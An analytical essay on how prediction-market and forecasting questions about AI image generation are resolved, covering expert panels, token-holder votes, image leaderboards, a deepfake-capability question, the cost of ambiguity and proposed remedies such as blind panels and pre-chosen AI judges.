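A panel has the advantage of several graders. Parallel Forecast, a forecasting project, set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteers with technical expertise in AI who would rule on questions from any forecasting project. One purpose was to judge what would have been possible. For example, someone might have predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program would play superhuman Othello after learning only from games against itself. If nobody had built the program, the prediction would count as wrong, even though the methods very plausibly existed by 2020. The Council could instead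 rule on whether someone could have built it.

The same approach could help when a company won't let people use a model that can draw a scene. However, technical experts have no special ability to decide whether a cup is near a box, and the Council's launch announcement gave no figures on how often its members agreed. It suggested choosing judges at random for each verdict, which makes them harder to lobby, but the verdict still depends on who is chosen. A panel should also give its reasons, so that forecasters can see how it applied the criterion.

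A vote can involve many more people, which makes one person's unusual strictness less important. On Polymarket, a real-money betting site, holders of a digital token called UMA decide the outcome if the official source is ambiguous, according to Orrery's page tracking one of the site's questions, *Will Recraft have the best Text-to-Image AI*. But voters may have bets on the outcome, nothing ensures that they look carefully, and a large majority can accept the same near miss.

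Finally, a question can resolve according to a published score. The score's publisher has already collected the grades, so nobody has to grade images at the deadline. But the resolution then depends on the publisher's method, and the platform may still intervene. Kalshi, another betting exchange, wrote a contract that would settle according to a chatbot leaderboard, but reserved the right to review the outcome before paying.

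### Using image leaderboards to settle bets

Public image leaderboards rank models by people's choices between pairs of images. *Image Generators in the Arena* describes one from the testing service Artificial Analysis, which gives two randomly chosen models the same prompt and lets the public pick between the results. Polymarket uses a similar leaderboard at arena.ai for questions about which company has the best text-to-image model.

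The rules for the September 2026 question left far less room for disagreement than judging a picture does. The winner would be the company with the highest-ranked model at noon Eastern time on September 30. If models had the same rank, the one listed higher would win, with alphabetical order as the last resort. If the leaderboard was offline, resolution would be delayed until it returned, and if it never did, the answer would be "Other".

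But few people bet on these questions, so the prices are poor evidence of what informed people expected. By July 28, the Recraft question had attracted $107 of trading, and its price had more than once moved over 30 points within an hour. Orrery's *Will Black Forest Labs have the best Text-to-Image AI* shows a July question whose price rose 38 points in a day on $138 of trading.

The score can also change when the images haven't. In 2026 Arena, which runs the leaderboard, removed about 15 percent of prompts as noise and recalculated the results, which generally raised the scores of stronger models and lowered those of weaker ones. A similar change shortly before a deadline could decide a close contest. Rankings also depend on the mix of prompts. On the leaderboard of January 28, 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 was 13th overall but sixth for portraits, so a site that attracted more portrait prompts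 might have ranked it higher.

People who can both bet and vote also have a reason to vote dishonestly. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) reports on manipulation in bitcoin markets, which also depend on a published number. The image markets involve so little money that cheating would hardly pay, but it could if those markets grew.

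BudgetPixel, which runs another image arena, has some protection against careless and dishonest votes. It mixes in pairs where people clearly prefer one image, gives less weight to voters who keep choosing the other, and limits daily votes. It ranks a model in a category after 40 votes, when a win rate near 50% still has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. A vendor can advertise a rank with a badge only if the model has at least 200 votes and a clear statistical lead over the next one. A betting market could adopt the badge rule, but it would also need a "no clear leader" option.

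Even a perfectly run leaderboard can only resolve questions about which company leads, not whether the leading model can draw, for example, a red cup to the left of two green books.

### The deepfakes question

The 2027 deepfakes question is whether people will be able to make "basically any photo" from a description and up to 50 sample images of the people they want in it, so its resolution can't rely on a leaderboard. The rules don't specify whether the limit of 50 applies to each person or to everyone in the picture together. The tool must be publicly available, and each image may take no more than an hour and cost no more than $100. In 2026 the market's probability was 81 percent, up from 66 percent in an earlier copy of *Instant deepfakes of anyone*.

 

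The limit of 50 could apply to each person or to everyone in the picture together, since the rules don't specify which.

In the comments on *Instant deepfakes of anyone*, the author acknowledged that the question requires the image both to be convincing and to match the prompt. Someone who gives each condition a 90 percent chance should give the two together a chance of 80 to 90 percent, depending on how closely they are linked.

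The author chose a best-of-ten rule because there are so many possible images that even one success in a hundred would be impressive. The rules also allow rewording. A NO requires clear descriptions that the model can't follow even after "multiple rephrasings", but the rules don't set the number of rewordings or the number of prompts to test.

These gaps could decide the result. Suppose a model gets a clear prompt right in 20 percent of its images. With ten images it succeeds at least once 89 percent of the time, but it succeeds on all of 20 such prompts only 10 percent of the time. If the tester can also try two more wordings of each prompt, with ten images each, the chance of succeeding on all 20 rises to 98 percent. (This assumes that attempts are independent and that the new wordings are no easier.)

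The image may have to include up to five different people. Suppose a model makes each face convincing half the time, independently of the others. In ten attempts, it will almost certainly produce a convincing picture of one person, but it has only a 27 percent chance of producing a picture with five convincing faces. The five-person limit at least prevents arguments about crowds. The author also suggested limiting each prompt to ten elements, not counting who is in the picture, but didn't add this to the rules.

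Content filters are harder to handle. A question can still resolve YES if a filter blocks only a fairly narrow category, such as sexual images, but it can resolve NO if the filter is so broad that it hides an inability to follow arbitrary descriptions. Many companies might block realistic pictures of real people in compromising situations, which is close to what deepfakes are for, and a refused prompt leaves no image to grade. One trader thought the technology was nearly ready and censorship was the only remaining obstacle.

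Another trader asked what would happen if a service met all the conditions but soon shut down for legal reasons. The author first thought it had to stay available, then leaned towards resolving YES if it had been publicly available at all. The written rules still don't settle this.

The author proposed a test of whether a fake is convincing. A judge studies the sample photos for five minutes, then sees one new real photo and one fake, with the samples no longer visible. If judges can pick out the fake with 90 percent accuracy, the answer is NO. Ten trials would be too few, because a judge whose true accuracy is 80 percent would get at least nine right in 38 percent of such tests. The test also doesn't measure whether the image matches its prompt, and another trader pointed out that unusual backgrounds or expressions could help judges identify the fake.

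Manifold's *Fully indistinguishable fast human deepfakes before 2030?* also uses error rates, although it concerns video. Its answer depends on whether its author knows of a detection method that misses fewer than 15 percent of fakes and wrongly flags fewer than 15 percent of real videos, using test videos the author chooses. With 20 fakes and 20 real videos, a method whose true error rates are both 10 percent would meet both limits only 46 percent of the time, so a numerical threshold still needs a stated sample size.

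Under the formula, the 81 percent price for the 2027 question implies an 87 percent chance that the capability will exist if traders expect the lenient grader from the earlier example. With the strict grader, the chance of YES could never exceed 60 percent, so traders at this price can't be expecting anyone that strict. Earlier, when the price was about 80 percent, the author thought it was too high and put the chance closer to 50 percent. The price alone can't show whether the traders disagreed with the author about the technology or expected more lenient grading.

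### How harmful are ambiguous resolutions?

aphyer (2024), in *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, discusses Polymarket's question on who would win Venezuela's 2024 presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* describes the resulting choice between following official information and following a consensus of credible reporting, with more than $6 million traded.

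One commenter on aphyer's post argued that disputes in about 5 percent of markets are tolerable because traders can allow for them in the price. Another compared such a market to a share with a 95 percent chance of tracking Google's stock and a 5 percent chance of tracking the number of hairs on its chief executive's head. Others disputed the rate. One estimated that 0.3 to 1 percent of Polymarket's questions resolve ambiguously, while another guessed that a third of AI questions on Metaculus and two thirds on Manifold are seriously ambiguous. None of these figures comes from a systematic count or is specific to images.

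The share of questions that turn out ambiguous makes a large difference to the forecast. Suppose a forecaster is 90 percent sure of YES, but ambiguous questions resolve as if by a coin toss. The forecast should fall to 88 percent if 5 percent of questions are ambiguous, and to 77 percent if a third are.

Spreading bets over many questions helps only if the ambiguous ones don't all resolve the same way. If one strict author resolves ten image questions, someone who bet YES on all of them may lose every borderline case. Image questions may also be ambiguous more often than most, because people tend to ask about tasks that models can almost do, and models produce near misses on those tasks.

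### Narrow wording or general principles

The usual remedy for ambiguity is tighter wording. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recommends guidelines for question writers on defining terms, giving concrete examples, using authoritative sources and leaving little room for discretion. A question about images could specify the prompts, the number of attempts and the maximum distance that counts as "near".

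Narrow wording can also produce an answer that few people think is right. *Mantic Monday*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that traders call someone who predicts events correctly but loses on a technicality a "rulescuck". A rule against all embellishment would likewise mark some correct images of Kasavu sarees as wrong.

*Systematizing Epistemics* argues for a more deliberate balance between rules and principles. Question writers can specify the details in advance, as American accounting rules do, or state general principles and a procedure for working out the details as needed, as international accounting rules more often do. Principles can cover things the writer didn't foresee, such as a new kind of image tool, but they give the person resolving the question more discretion, so forecasters have to predict that person's judgment.

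Discussion of the essay produced a compromise in which the author's intent settles unclear wording but can't overrule clear wording. But people disagree about which wording is clear, as one participant objected. Brow describes such a dispute in *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as ‘No’*. Traders argued about whether a US military operation in Venezuela was an invasion. As with many borderline images, they disagreed more about how to classify the event than about whether it had happened.

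The compromise suits image questions if the author also gives examples. A written rule can settle whether an image must show exactly two books. For "a robot helping a robot", a statement of purpose and a few graded pictures would probably be more useful than a long definition.

### What 1,499 automated questions show

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes forecasting questions and later resolves them. AI agents with web access drafted 14,073 questions, and other agents checked whether each was good, clear and resolvable by a program. Filtering on these checks and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions.

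The researchers estimate that about 96 percent of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous and that the system resolved about 95 percent correctly. Both estimates come from a random sample of 100 questions that an expert forecaster resolved by hand. The expert found that three needed to be annulled, and the researchers used this to estimate an annulment rate of 3.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 1.1 to 8.4 percent. They compare this with about 8 percent at Metaculus, but the interval is too wide to be sure that the automated questions were better. In a separate review, experts rated 8 percent of 149 questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

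The system made four errors in the sample. It gave two wrong yes/no answers and answered two questions that it should have annulled, so it annulled only one of the three questions that had no proper answer. Three is a very small number, but the full set of 1,499 questions also suggests that the system annuls too few. The three Gemini agents that resolved the questions would not have annulled any by themselves. All five annulments came from another model, which the researchers used when the three agents disagreed.

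None of the 12 topics in the set concerned images. The questions were about subjects such as regulation, court cases, wars and hurricanes, where the system could look for a reported fact. In all three cases that needed annulling, the necessary data were unavailable. Image questions can pose a different problem, because people can look at the same picture and grade it differently, so the 96 and 95 percent figures may not hold for them.

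### Remedies

| Remedy | What people already do | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Sample images graded in advance | Train and check graders with them | Publish them with a forecasting question |
| Panel blind to the stakes | Hide model names from voters | Hide the bets and the pass rule from a resolution panel |
| Rules for substitutes and access | Write them into live questions | Measure whether they prevent disputes |
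| Resolving to the share who accept | Resolve some questions to a percentage | Use the share from a panel of graders |
| AI judge chosen in advance | Resolve questions about reported facts | Use one for disputed pictures |

Sample images would let forecasters see how strict the grader is before they make a forecast. A question's author could generate images with current models, include several near misses, and publish a grade and a reason for each. *KnowVis* trained its graders on boundary cases, but its results don't isolate the effect of that training. A small sample also leaves the grader's error rate uncertain. If a grader correctly rejects 20 incorrect images, its true rate of wrong acceptance could still be as high as 14 percent. Under a best-of-ten rule, a grader with that rate would pass a prompt 78 percent of the time even if all ten images were incorrect.

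A grader's standards can also change before the deadline. In the Community Scorers project, one community's grader repeated some ratings after six months, and the two rounds agreed only moderately. Regrading the samples at resolution, without looking at the original grades, would show whether the grader's standards had changed.

A blind panel wouldn't know who had bet on what or which company had made each image. BudgetPixel already removes hints about the model from its images. For a best-of-ten question, the organizers should also avoid telling the panel that one acceptance is enough, and mix the images with others whose grades are already known. Blinding removes one source of bias, but it doesn't make a vague criterion clearer. The evidence on forecasting questions discussed here also includes no direct comparison of blind and informed panels.

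Rules for substitutes and access should cover cases where a model disappears, changes its name or refuses a prompt. The $100 limit and Polymarket's plan for an offline leaderboard are existing examples. Refusals need a rule because the way they are counted can reverse the result. Suppose a model must succeed on at least 75 percent of 20 prompts, and it refuses four and succeeds on 13 of the other 16. It passes with 81 percent if refusals are excluded, but fails with 65 percent if they count as failures.

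A question can resolve to the share of graders who accept an image, so that nobody has to give a yes or no verdict on a picture that divides people. If 60 of 100 graders accept it, the question resolves to 60 percent. Some question writers on Manifold have been willing to resolve uncertain questions to a percentage, but they choose the percentage themselves. The standard error of a 60 percent share is 22 percentage points with five graders and 5 points with 100 graders. The share still depends on who the graders are, and forecasters would be predicting opinion about the picture instead of a plain fact about the model.

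This remedy also needs care when there are ten images. If only 20 percent of people would accept each image, and five graders judge each one, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one image gets a majority by luck. One group of graders should therefore choose the best image, and a different group should grade it to estimate the share of people who would accept it.

a16z crypto proposes choosing an AI judge for difficult contracts and locking it in before trading begins. Traders could then test the judge on sample images, and it would have no money at stake. But automatic judges can become less accurate as image models change, so a judge locked in for several years might be out of date by the deadline. The question's author could allow a newer judge if it matched people's grades on a fixed set of images at least as well as the original, but someone would still have to collect those grades.
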